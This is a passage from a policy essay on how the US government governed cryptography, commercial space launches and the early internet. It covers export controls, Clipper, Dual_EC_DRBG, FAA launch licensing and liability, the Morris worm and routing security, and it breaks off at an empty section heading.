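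The NSA was divided over whether to keep Nicolai's scrambler secret. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an internal history in which the research staff and the staff who protected American communications both opposed a secrecy order. One of their leaders said it was too late because so much of the technique was already public. The Operations staff, who intercepted foreign messages, wanted the order. After bad publicity, the government withdrew both inventors' secrecy orders within months.

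Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, first tried legislation. His lawyers drafted a bill for a board that could hold back sensitive cryptographic research for up to five years, with prison for violators, but Congress never seriously considered it. He then turned to persuasion and in January 1979 gave the first public speech by an NSA director. A panel of the American Council on Education agreed on a system in which authors could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Hellman voted for it, while Davida opposed any controls. The NSA asked for few changes to the papers it received.

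Vermeer considers this period a success because officials had persuaded academics that the security concern was legitimate. But the system required little of researchers, and it gave the NSA no power over anyone who refused to submit a paper.

### Encryption as a munition

The NSA kept far more power over exports. The State Department put encryption on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, so companies needed a licence to export it, and the department relied on the NSA's advice about licences. From 1992 the department usually approved mass-market software quickly if it used 40-bit keys. Netscape, for example, offered its web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to foreigners.

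A 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion DES keys a second. It found a key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would take to try every key at three different key lengths.

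| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

The times are based on an equally fast machine for each kind of encryption, but a 40-bit key was weak even without special equipment. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used idle computers to break one of these keys from Netscape's browser in eight days.

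The export rules could not stop strong encryption from spreading. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away a program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and it soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which people could legally mail abroad and scan back into a computer.

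The rules were more effective against companies with products to sell. Vermeer concludes that they probably limited the spread of strong encryption, though determined people could still get it, and that American software companies lost some foreign business because of them. The rules also made strong encryption less common in the United States, partly because companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product.

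### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton White House proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip for telephones. The chip would encrypt conversations with a strong, secret method that the NSA had designed, but the government would keep a way to decrypt them, an arrangement called key escrow.

Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two halves. NIST held one and the Treasury Department held the other. Before a conversation, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves, rebuild the permanent key and decrypt the conversation. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check, so callers could not leave it out.

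In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the check. The check used a 16-bit number, so a meaningless block would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. On a prototype card that used the same system, each attempt took 38 milliseconds, so finding a block that worked took about 42 minutes on average. He could then use the NSA's encryption with a block that was useless to investigators. The delay made the method awkward for telephone calls, but less so for e-mail.

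Clipper was already unpopular. Civil liberties groups distrusted the escrow, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt. NIST had adopted the system as a voluntary standard in February 1994, so manufacturers could ignore it, and most did. The government itself bought several thousand of AT&T's Clipper telephones, but it was too small a customer to create a market.

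### The end of most export controls

In 1996, a National Research Council committee reported on encryption at the request of Congress. Most of its members had security clearances and had seen classified evidence. The committee concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and recommended easing export controls, starting with 56-bit products. Vermeer dates the beginning of the end of the old system to this report.

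That November Clinton took most commercial encryption off the Munitions List and put it under the Commerce Department, which controls civilian goods with military uses. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Commerce was more sympathetic to exporters than the State Department, but it still had to consult the defence and law enforcement agencies.

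Daniel Bernstein had been challenging the rules in court since 1995. When he was a graduate student at Berkeley, the State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that requiring a licence for publication was unconstitutional. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before that panel could do so. Bernstein's victory added to the pressure on the government but left no binding appeal ruling.

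From January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after one technical review. People could publish source code online if they notified the government. Reporting duties and bans on sales to some countries remained.

Products with weak export keys stayed in use long afterwards. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-strength encryption, which by then was easy to break. Vermeer also connects the practice of weakening keys for export to flaws that researchers reported in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use in many countries. One of TETRA's encryption methods had a nominal 80-bit key but an effective strength of only 32 bits.

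### A powerful agency with a different job

The NSA had the expertise and budget a risk owner needs, and through the export system it could inspect companies' products and delay their sales. But its legal duties were to collect foreign intelligence and protect the government's own systems. Weak encryption in a foreign bank's software could help it collect intelligence, and the NSA was not accountable if the same weakness exposed American customers to theft.

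In 1977 President Jimmy Carter came close to creating a counterweight to the NSA. He left the agency in charge of encryption for national security but gave the Commerce Department responsibility for protecting other sensitive information, such as data on currency exchange. The NSA and the Pentagon resisted for the rest of his presidency, and he left office without settling the dispute. The Computer Security Act did not create a counterweight either, because it covered only federal computers. The Federal Trade Commission could sue companies that misled customers about security, but it had no general power to set a minimum key length in advance.

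One argument for keeping codebreaking and security in the same agency is that people who break codes know which ones are weak, as the NSA's work on DES showed. In 1987 the NSA proposed replacing DES with something stronger, but the banks had already invested in DES equipment and asked it not to. Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, said in 2016 that he answered to the British prime minister at least as much for the country's cyber security as for intelligence, and that year GCHQ opened a national centre to advise companies. But outsiders cannot easily tell which job took priority in a particular decision, because the reasons are secret.

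Some of the NSA's fears proved exaggerated. In 1979 its mathematician Robert Kibler expected public-key products to hamper its analysts and erode its technical lead. Bomgardner concludes that the NSA continued to do its work successfully, often with help from academics like Diffie. Outsiders cannot check that judgment, which comes from the NSA's own history centre.

### A standard with a suspected back door

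Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys. If an attacker can predict the numbers, even a long key gives no protection. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had chosen two constants in that method might know a secret relationship between them. Anyone who knew it could predict the rest of the output from a short stretch.

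In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had deliberately weakened an encryption standard. That month NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, a method in the standard, and later removed it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening a product.

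NIST had few cryptographers of its own and still had to consult the NSA. In 2014 outside experts advised it to hire more and to make its decisions independently. Others besides American spies could exploit such a weakness. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which made firewalls for companies and governments, announced that someone had tampered with its software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced a constant in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG and could probably use the change to read customers' private traffic.

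### Preparing for quantum computers

In 1994 Peter Shor, then at Bell Laboratories, showed that a large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Nobody has publicly demonstrated one. But a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists, so messages that must stay secret for decades are already at risk.

NIST has handled the replacement much more openly than it handled DES. In 2016 it invited cryptographers from any country to submit methods, then published the designs so others could attack them. Some candidates failed, including one that researchers broke in 2022 in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024, and that November it proposed ending federal use of the vulnerable methods after 2035.

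Google and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began using an early version of one new method before NIST had finished the standard. Their customers got the protection through ordinary software updates. Replacing encryption in medical devices and industrial equipment will take longer, because some of these machines stay in service for decades and are hard to update. NIST can recommend what their owners should install but has no power to require it.

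## Space launch: one licensing office after the end of the state monopoly

The United States adapted its first satellite launchers from missiles. Atlas and Titan began as intercontinental missiles, and Delta was based on Thor, a shorter-range missile. Companies manufactured all three, but according to the FAA's *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry*, between 1963 and 1982 they manufactured them only under contract to NASA or the Defense Department. A company that wanted to put a communications satellite into orbit had to go to NASA, which bought the rocket and supervised the contractor that launched it.

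In the late 1970s the government decided to fly nearly all satellites, including commercial ones, on NASA's reusable Space Shuttle and to phase out almost every other rocket. The Shuttle first flew in 1981, and the government stopped funding production of the older rockets in 1983. By then the Shuttle clearly could not fly often enough to meet demand, and Europe's Ariane rocket, first launched in 1979, was already competing to launch commercial satellites.

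### Conestoga and its permits

On 9 September 1982 Space Services, a Texas company led by the former astronaut Deke Slayton, launched its Conestoga I rocket from Matagorda Island, off the Texas coast. It carried a dummy payload about 190 miles up and fell into the Gulf of Mexico ten and a half minutes after lift-off. This was the first successful private launch in the United States, although the motor came from a Minuteman missile.

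No agency was responsible for approving private launches, so Space Services had to satisfy every agency whose rules might apply. The State Department treated the launch as an arms export because the rocket would leave the country. The FAA controlled the airspace, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controlled the radio frequencies. The FAA counts 18 agencies and 22 federal statutes, while the House Science Committee's *A Review of the Office of Space Commerce's Mission Authorization Proposal* puts the number of agencies at over 20. Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, said in January 1984 that space companies might need permits from as many as 17 agencies.

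Dividing responsibility by use had let some biotechnology products escape review, but it hindered the Conestoga launch because many agencies could delay it and none could approve it as a whole. A single licensing agency therefore made it easier for rocket companies to get permission to launch.

### How Transportation got the job

Congressman Daniel Akaka wanted the Commerce Department to take the lead, while Senator Ernest Hollings preferred the FAA. Others suggested the State Department or NASA. Talking points in the CIA's files gave Commerce "a slight edge" over Transportation because the lead agency would need to promote American rockets at home and abroad. The Transportation Department argued that it had experience deregulating airlines and railways, and President Reagan chose it for that reason in November 1983. The aim was to remove obstacles to the industry and regulate it only as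 much as public safety and the country's international obligations required.

Reagan made the choice official with an executive order on 24 February 1984. According to The Space Review's *Congress and commerce in the final frontier (part 1)*, Congress and the industry also wanted a statute so that a later president could not simply rearrange the system. The Commercial Space Launch Act, which became law on 30 October, required a licence for anyone launching a rocket from the United States and for Americans launching from abroad. A new office under the Secretary of Transportation issued the licences until November 1995, when it moved to the FAA. Congress extended licensing to re-entry in 1998.

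The office has the powers of a risk owner for private launches. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains that the FAA can inspect sites, set safety rules, suspend or revoke licences and impose fines of up to $100,000 a day for violations. It has 180 days to decide on a complete application and must tell two congressional committees if it misses the deadline. But it must also promote the industry it regulates, a combination of roles that Congress had ended for nuclear power a decade earlier.

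NASA had the most experience with civilian launches, but it did not become the licensor because it was competing for the same customers. Private rocket companies would have needed permission from their main rival. The FAA still does not license launches that the government conducts for itself, and the agency conducting them is responsible for their safety.

### Challenger and the market for private launches

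For more than a year after the Act, few companies wanted to sell launches because they could not compete with the subsidised Shuttle. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal in one of its boosters. The night before, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had advised against launching, but their managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged it. A presidential commission criticised NASA's decision-making, and the Shuttle did not fly again until September 1988. NASA had to answer publicly for the disaster, but no outside licensor could have stopped the launch.

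That August Reagan took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle. NASA could carry them only if they needed the Shuttle's unique capabilities or there were special foreign policy reasons. The agency had opposed giving up the business. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Should Give a Green Light to Private Space Launchers*, which advocated the change, reported that NASA had cast the only dissenting vote when a cabinet-level council considered it.

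Satellite owners could now buy launches directly from rocket builders, who leased launch sites from NASA or the Air Force. In 1988 Reagan directed government agencies to buy commercial launches too. Space Services made the first licensed launch in March 1989, and McDonnell Douglas put a satellite into orbit under another licence that August. Like the Atomic Energy Commission for reactors, the licensing office was therefore in place before there was much of an industry to resist it. But the market opened because the government stopped competing in it, not because of the Act alone.

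### Why the state answers for private rockets

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a country responsible for its national activities in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. It must authorise private activities and continue to supervise them. The treaty makes no exception for companies that design and pay for their own rockets.

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a "launching state" is any country that launches an object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility. The launching state must pay for damage the object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. For damage to another country's spacecraft in orbit, the injured country has to prove fault. Several countries can be launching states for the same flight, which helps explain why the FAA licenses American companies' launches from places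 such as New Zealand's Mahia Peninsula.

In 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. A private launch caused a much smaller problem in January 2025, when SpaceX's Starship broke up during a test and debris fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory. The only confirmed damage to public property was to a vehicle, and it was minor. The FAA grounded Starship and required an investigation, which SpaceX led under the agency's supervision.

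The treaties give the United States a reason to control private launches that it does not have for private encryption software or DNA laboratories, but they do not require it to put one agency in charge. It could have kept the many separate approvals that Conestoga needed, and it chose a single office largely because companies found those approvals cumbersome.

### Who pays after an accident

Rocket companies told Congress in 1987 that they could not be sure of buying enough insurance. Their European competitor, Arianespace, had government backing against very large claims. Congress responded in 1988 with a scheme that resembles the Price-Anderson Act for reactors, except that the company remains liable for damages above the limit of the government's coverage.

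Before each launch, the FAA calculates the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss that it considers reasonably likely. For injuries and damage to the public, its rules exclude losses with a probability below one in ten million. The launch company must insure itself up to this amount or show that it can pay another way. The requirement cannot exceed $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property. If the most insurance available worldwide at a reasonable cost is less than that, the lower amount is the limit.

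The government may then pay up to another $1.5 billion, in 1989 dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space* put this limit at $3.1 billion in 2018, and inflation has since raised it to roughly $4 billion.

Suppose a rocket veers off course and hits an oil terminal in Texas. The FAA had set the maximum probable loss at $200 million, but successful claims from the public total $4.5 billion.

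| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The first $200 million | The company's insurers | $200 million |
| The next $4 billion | The federal government | $4 billion |
| Everything above $4.2 billion | The company | $300 million |

If the claims were only $150 million, the insurers would pay all of them. The government's layer is less certain than it looks in the table, because the regulations in the eCFR allow payment only if Congress provides the money. The government will not cover wilful misconduct by the company. A small firm might be unable to pay the last $300 million, and victims would then have to recover what they could through its bankruptcy.

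If the terminal were in Mexico, the Mexican government could claim the full $4.5 billion from the United States under the Liability Convention, which sets no limit on liability. The U.S. government would owe Mexico whatever the company could not pay. By 2018 no claim had exceeded the insured amount, and in June 2026 the FAA said that no licensed or permitted launch or re-entry had ever injured a member of the public. Congress has repeatedly renewed the government's promise to share the cost, most recently until September 2028.

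### Passengers and satellites

The FAA protects people under or near a rocket's path much more fully than the people inside it. In 2004 Congress barred the agency from writing most safety rules for passengers and crew for eight years, so that the new industry could gain experience. The FAA can still act against a design or practice that has already caused a serious injury or a dangerous near miss, and companies must tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent. Congress has extended the restriction several times, most recently until the end of 2027. According to SpaceNews, companies argued that they still lacked the experience to develop good practices, while the FAA wanted the restriction to expire.

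In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over California during a test flight, killing the co-pilot. He had unlocked its movable tail too early. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the builder, Scaled Composites, had not protected the craft against this single human error. It also found no clear boundary between the questions FAA staff could ask to protect the public and those that concerned only the flight's success. NASA sets safety requirements for its astronauts through its contracts, but private passengers have no comparable customer negotiating for them.

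Once a satellite is in orbit, the FAA has little authority over it until it re-enters. The FAA can examine a payload before launch, but it leaves communications satellites to the FCC and Earth-observation satellites to the Commerce Department. In 2018 the FCC fined Swarm Technologies $900,000 after the company launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket without permission. The FCC had refused a licence because it feared the satellites would be too small to track reliably. Although the risk was mainly one of collision, the FCC could act because the satellites used radios.

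Private space stations, fuel depots and craft that repair or remove other satellites do not fit neatly into these categories, but Article VI still requires the United States to supervise them. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) describes a long dispute over which department should do so. The Obama administration chose Transportation, but Republicans in Congress preferred Commerce, and their bill nearly passed in 2018. In 2023, President Biden sent Congress a proposal as a House committee was about to consider a very different one, and neither became law.

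### The order of August 2025

President Trump tried to settle the matter without Congress in an executive order, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (2025), published in the Federal Register. The order, signed on 13 August, gave Commerce 150 days to propose a way of authorising new activities in orbit, but excluded human spaceflight, even though private stations need crews. Trump also told the Transportation Secretary to revise the launch rules, speed up or eliminate environmental reviews, and put a political appointee in charge of the FAA's space office.

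In response, Commerce proposed an optional certificate. Companies would submit a single application, which the department would circulate to the other agencies. The Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* (2026), published in March, said this would give operators more certainty. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that supports the basic design, objected that Congress had never given Commerce authority over most activities in space. The department announced the first companies in a pilot scheme that November, but Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026) notes that certificates issued during the pilot have no direct legal effect. Companies still need their existing FAA and FCC licences.

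The launch rules also changed slowly. The FAA had already issued a simplified set of regulations, Part 450, in 2020. They specify the level of safety a company must achieve but let it propose its own methods. Companies complained that the FAA took too long to assess those methods, while officials blamed incomplete applications and the difficulty of reviewing new rockets. By January 2026, the order's deadline for reconsidering Part 450 had passed without a published proposal (Berrelez, Padres and colleagues, *2025 Space Wrap-Up*, 2026). All licences moved to Part 450 that March, but the FAA had scheduled the change years before the order.

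In July 2026 the FAA proposed to waive 13 statutes for launch licences and spaceports. Holland & Knight's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) lists the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act among them. In October the FAA made five proposals to simplify Part 450, including one that would let companies ignore hypothetical bystanders when they calculate the effects of a distant explosion. On 5 November it proposed three more changes, mainly to the rules on when a company must abort a flight. It also issued a final rule, which *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a law firm's review of the package, describes as minor technical corrections. The larger overhaul is due in 2027.

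The White House wants American sites to be able to handle 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, and the FAA expects to license 10,000 a year by 2035, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. By June 2026 the FAA had authorised about 1,170 in total. It limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to 1 in 10,000 for each launch or re-entry. If every flight were exactly at that limit, 1,000 flights a year would cause an average of one death or serious injury every ten years, and 10,000 would cause one every year. Many flights are safer than the limit requires, but the rule does not limit the yearly total.

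### Dependence on SpaceX

SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, conducts most American launches. The Congressional Research Service put the company's share at five in six, including launches of its own satellites. ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026) reports that the United States made 217 of the world's 329 commercial launches in 2025. SpaceX flew its Falcon 9 rocket 165 times that year, about three-quarters of the American total, mostly to carry satellites for its own internet service, Starlink.

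The government helped create this position. NASA owned the Shuttles that contractors built for it, but in 2006 it began paying companies to develop spacecraft that they would own themselves. SpaceX started regular cargo deliveries to the International Space Station in 2012 and carried its first astronauts there in its Dragon capsule in 2020. NASA saved money and no longer had to rely on Russian capsules, but it did not own the vehicle.

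The risk of relying on a private company to carry astronauts became clear on 5 June 2025. During a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was then the only American spacecraft carrying crews to the International Space Station, because Boeing's Starliner had developed thruster faults and helium leaks on its first crewed flight in 2024. Musk withdrew the threat within hours.

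The FAA's licensing powers would not have helped, because they allow it to forbid a flight but not to require one. NASA could have enforced its contract in court, but a lawsuit would not have produced another capsule. NASA also had little leverage as a customer. Musk had said two days earlier that SpaceX expected revenue of about $15.5 billion in 2025, of which NASA would provide $1.1 billion, or 7 percent. The bargaining rule depends on the threat of withdrawing those orders, and that threat was weak because NASA would have had to rely on Russia again to fly its astronauts.

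The government's dependence on SpaceX has not stopped the FAA from acting against the company. The FAA grounded the Falcon 9 three times in 2024, never for much more than two weeks, and proposed $633,009 in fines for alleged licence violations during two launches in 2023. Astronomy's *Commercial spaceflight receives boost with Trump order* reports that Musk vowed to sue over the fines. Grounding the rocket for several months would be a harder decision, since it would also delay military satellites and NASA's crews.

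The Pentagon has tried to keep alternatives to SpaceX available by dividing its orders. In April 2025 the Space Force planned to give SpaceX 28 of 54 important military launches, United Launch Alliance 19 and Blue Origin seven. NASA has had less success with crew capsules. In November 2025 it decided that the next flight of Boeing's Starliner would carry only cargo. The Wall Street Journal had reported that July that a White House review of SpaceX's contracts found most of them too important to cancel.

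## The internet: public funding, the 1995 handover and network security

The United States government paid for the first computer networks, as it had for the first rockets, and later let companies take over. But it did not set up a licensing office for the internet. When the National Science Foundation (NSF) shut down its national network in April 1995, no agency gained the power to require the companies that replaced it to secure their networks.

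### Who built it

The Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, started a network named ARPANET in 1969. Its contractor, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, built the switching computers, and university researchers wrote much of the software. ARPANET broke each message into small packets, which shared the lines with other traffic and rejoined at their destination. ARPANET's managers mainly wanted researchers to be able to share expensive computers. Merit Network's *NSFNET* repeats a common story that the agency wanted a network that could survive a nuclear attack, but that was the aim of an earlier design by Paul Baran at RAND.

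In the 1970s DARPA also paid for the internet protocols, the common rules that let separate networks exchange packets. ARPANET adopted them in January 1983. Later that year the Defense Department moved its operational traffic to a separate network, Milnet, because ARPANET was crowded and officials wanted tighter control over who could reach military computers. The Defense Communications Agency managed Milnet. The researchers stayed on ARPANET under DARPA, which saw its job as developing new technology rather than running a proven network.

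NSF opened its own network, NSFNET, in 1986 to connect its supercomputer centres. By mid-1987 the network was overloaded, and NSF chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster backbone, the main lines to which smaller networks connect. IBM supplied the equipment and MCI the telephone circuits. Both companies contributed more than their agreements required, and according to Merit they gained experience they later used in commercial products. The backbone connected 217 networks in July 1988 and more than 50,000 when it closed.

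ARPANET was therefore a state project that contractors carried out. NSFNET is harder to classify. NSF paid for the backbone and decided its purpose, but GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) cites one official's estimate that universities had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in local and regional networks, compared with about $50 million of federal money. Companies then built most of the network the public came to use. But the first serious security failure occurred in 1988, while federal agencies were still paying for the backbones.

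### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It exploited flaws in two utility programs, guessed passwords, and used a feature that let people move between trusted machines without logging in again. Both flaws were in a version of the Unix operating system developed at the University of California, Berkeley, that DARPA had helped to fund. The worm destroyed no files, but it ran so many copies of itself that computers slowed to a halt.

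Press reports said that the Morris worm had infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet. That number apparently came from someone at MIT who estimated that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected and applied the same share to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. GAO found no official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one.

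Berkeley programmers posted fixes within two days, and university experts did most of the work to stop the worm. But many users did not know whom to tell, and those who disconnected their computers cut themselves off from news of the fixes. A month later, several manufacturers had still not supplied fixes for their own versions of Unix. In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under a 1986 computer crime law, and a judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. The manufacturers and universities had no comparable duty to fix their machines.

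DARPA set up a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in mid-November 1988. Five people ran its coordination centre, and over 100 specialists agreed to help when needed. The team collected reports of flaws and circulated repairs, but GAO noted that CERT "has no authority" and could only make recommendations.

GAO recommended that the White House science office create an interagency group to set security policy for the whole internet. The office did not intend to do so, and GAO closed the recommendation as "Not Implemented". Even if created, the group would have coordinated agencies rather than regulated companies. A DARPA official defended the existing arrangement, saying decentralisation had given the internet the flexibility to grow.

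The worm is evidence that an agency can build a technology for the state without becoming responsible for its dangers. Federal agencies had paid for the protocols, the backbones and some of the flawed software, yet none was accountable for the security of the whole network. This was partly because universities and other users owned the computers that the worm infected, and each was responsible for its own security. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, owned its plants and the plutonium in them.

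### How commercial traffic got in

NSF provided its backbone to support "open research and education", according to the policy that Partan (1992) posted online. A company could use the backbone to work with university scientists but not to sell things. NSF still encouraged the regional networks to sign up commercial customers, because the customers' fees would reduce the cost for everyone. Those customers' business traffic had to take another route.

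In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI formed a non-profit company, Advanced Network & Services, to run the backbone. The following year it set up a commercial subsidiary that sold capacity on the same lines. Competitors complained that public money was helping a rival. Cook (1994) reported in *Conditions of NSFnet privatization apparently not Enforced* that NSF's inspector general had found the agency skipped several internal reviews before approving the arrangement. The inspector general still concluded, with less confidence, that the official responsible had acted appropriately.

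Three of the competitors opened their own exchange in 1991, where member networks could pass commercial traffic to one another without using NSF's backbone. In 1992 Congress allowed NSF to support networks that also carried traffic unrelated to research and education. But at a House hearing that March, *Management of NSF Network* (Habermann, Hood and colleagues, 1992), Nico Habermann of NSF stressed that the government programme primarily served research and education, not "general purpose usage". NSF did not see itself as supervising a public communications system.

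### What the plan of 1993 provided

NSF published its plan for the handover in *Network Access Point Manager, Routing Arbiter, Regional Network Providers* (1993). Contractors would run exchange points open to any kind of traffic, with priority for New York, Chicago and California. Regional networks would buy long-distance service from competing companies. NSF would help the regional networks pay their fees, but by less each year, and stop within four years. It would keep only a fast research network for the supercomputer centres and other demanding users. Merit ended the old backbone service on 30 April 1995.

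The manager of each exchange point had to propose its own reliability and security standards and a way to ensure they were met. NSF ranked these proposals fourth among the six criteria specific to the manager's job, after the operating plan, the connection fees and policies, and the location. The standards applied to the exchange point, not to the networks that connected there.

NSF also paid for a shared database of routes, so that networks could find out how to reach one another. Its draft plan (National Science Foundation, 1992) gave this task to a "Routing Authority". The final version renamed the organisation a "Routing Arbiter" and described its service as "available (but not mandatory)". Networks at the exchange points had to help keep the database up to date, but they did not have to use it.

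NSF kept a little influence through its grants. Schools and universities funded under its *Connections to the Internet* programme had to choose internet providers that sent the Routing Arbiter their routes to research and education sites. A provider that did not want those customers could ignore the condition, just as a laboratory without NIH money could ignore the rules on recombinant DNA.

When Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited its licensing and inspection powers. NSF had no such powers to pass on. Congress had created it in 1950 to promote science, and NSF managed NSFNET through agreements with the organisations it funded. Once it stopped paying them, its conditions lapsed. The FCC regulated telephone companies, but in 1980 it had decided to leave computer services that ran over telephone lines largely unregulated.

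### The choice of private governance

In February 1997, a contributor to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, wrote that NSF was "already out of the picture" apart from one contract with Network Solutions, a company that registered domain names such as those ending in .com. Computers find one another by numerical addresses, so someone has to keep a master list that connects names to numbers. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, supervised the top level of that list under government contracts.

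In July 1997 President Clinton published a policy on electronic commerce whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. It also called for governments to avoid undue restrictions, although the administration kept its export rules on encryption. Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatize the domain name system. In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of several central name servers to copy the list of top-level domains from his computer instead of one at Network Solutions, and they did. Ira Magaziner, Clinton's adviser on internet policy, demanded that he reverse the change, and Postel complied. The government had authority over the list, but in practice it relied on a few engineers to cooperate.

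The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, took over the coordination of names and addresses in 1998 under an agreement with the Commerce Department. The department gave up its remaining contract in October 2016. ICANN has put security requirements in its contracts with the companies that run domain name endings, but it has no power to inspect internet providers or tell them how to send traffic.

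### Routing on trust

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Engineers from Cisco and IBM devised the protocol in 1989, and NSFNET was among its first users. BGP has no built-in way to check that an announcement is true. A network that receives one normally accepts it and passes it on.

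On 22 February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses, and on 24 February Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them as its own. It intended to divert only domestic traffic, but a large carrier in Hong Kong passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. When two announcements overlap, routers follow the one that covers fewer addresses, so most of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and the site was largely unreachable for about two hours. Others have falsified routes deliberately, including thieves who in 2018 sent visitors to a fake copy of a cryptocurrency site and stole about $150,000.

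Engineers standardised a partial remedy in 2012. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a digitally signed record naming the network that may announce it. Other networks can then check announcements against the record and reject those that conflict with it. If YouTube had signed such a record and the Hong Kong carrier had checked it, the carrier would have dropped the false route. The remedy does not stop an attacker who falsely claims to have a path to the correct network. It also works only if other networks check the records.

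Several federal agencies have worked on the problem.

| Agency | What it did about routing | Why it could not order a fix |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Paid for the shared route database in the 1990s | It could only attach conditions to its funding |
| DARPA and the Department of Homeland Security | Funded research on secure routing | They had no authority over private networks |
| NIST | Helped to develop standards and published guidance | Its standards do not bind private companies |
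| Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House | Published a plan in 2024 | It could only make recommendations to companies |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Joined the White House in a working group with industry | It can give orders to civilian federal agencies but not to internet providers |
| FCC | Proposed reporting rules in 2024 | Its main legal basis failed in court |

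In June 2024 the FCC proposed that broadband providers write confidential plans for routing security and update them at least once a year. The nine largest would also have had to file progress reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Secure Routing Plans for Providers* (2024), the commission based its authority mainly on its recent decision to classify broadband as a telecommunications service, like the telephone. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in January 2025. The proposal would have covered only broadband providers, although cloud companies, universities and foreign networks also announce routes.

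MeriTalk reported that the White House's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024) made more than a dozen recommendations to network operators and the government. The White House did not claim any power over private networks. *US Government Networks Get a Security Boost* (Polk, 2024) welcomed the roadmap on behalf of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports a voluntary code for network operators, but noted that the United States had long lagged behind the rest of the world. In 2024, about 70 percent of routes in Europe had valid signed records, compared with roughly 40 percent in North America. Many US federal agencies had not signed records for their own addresses.

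### Salt Typhoon and the FCC's reversal

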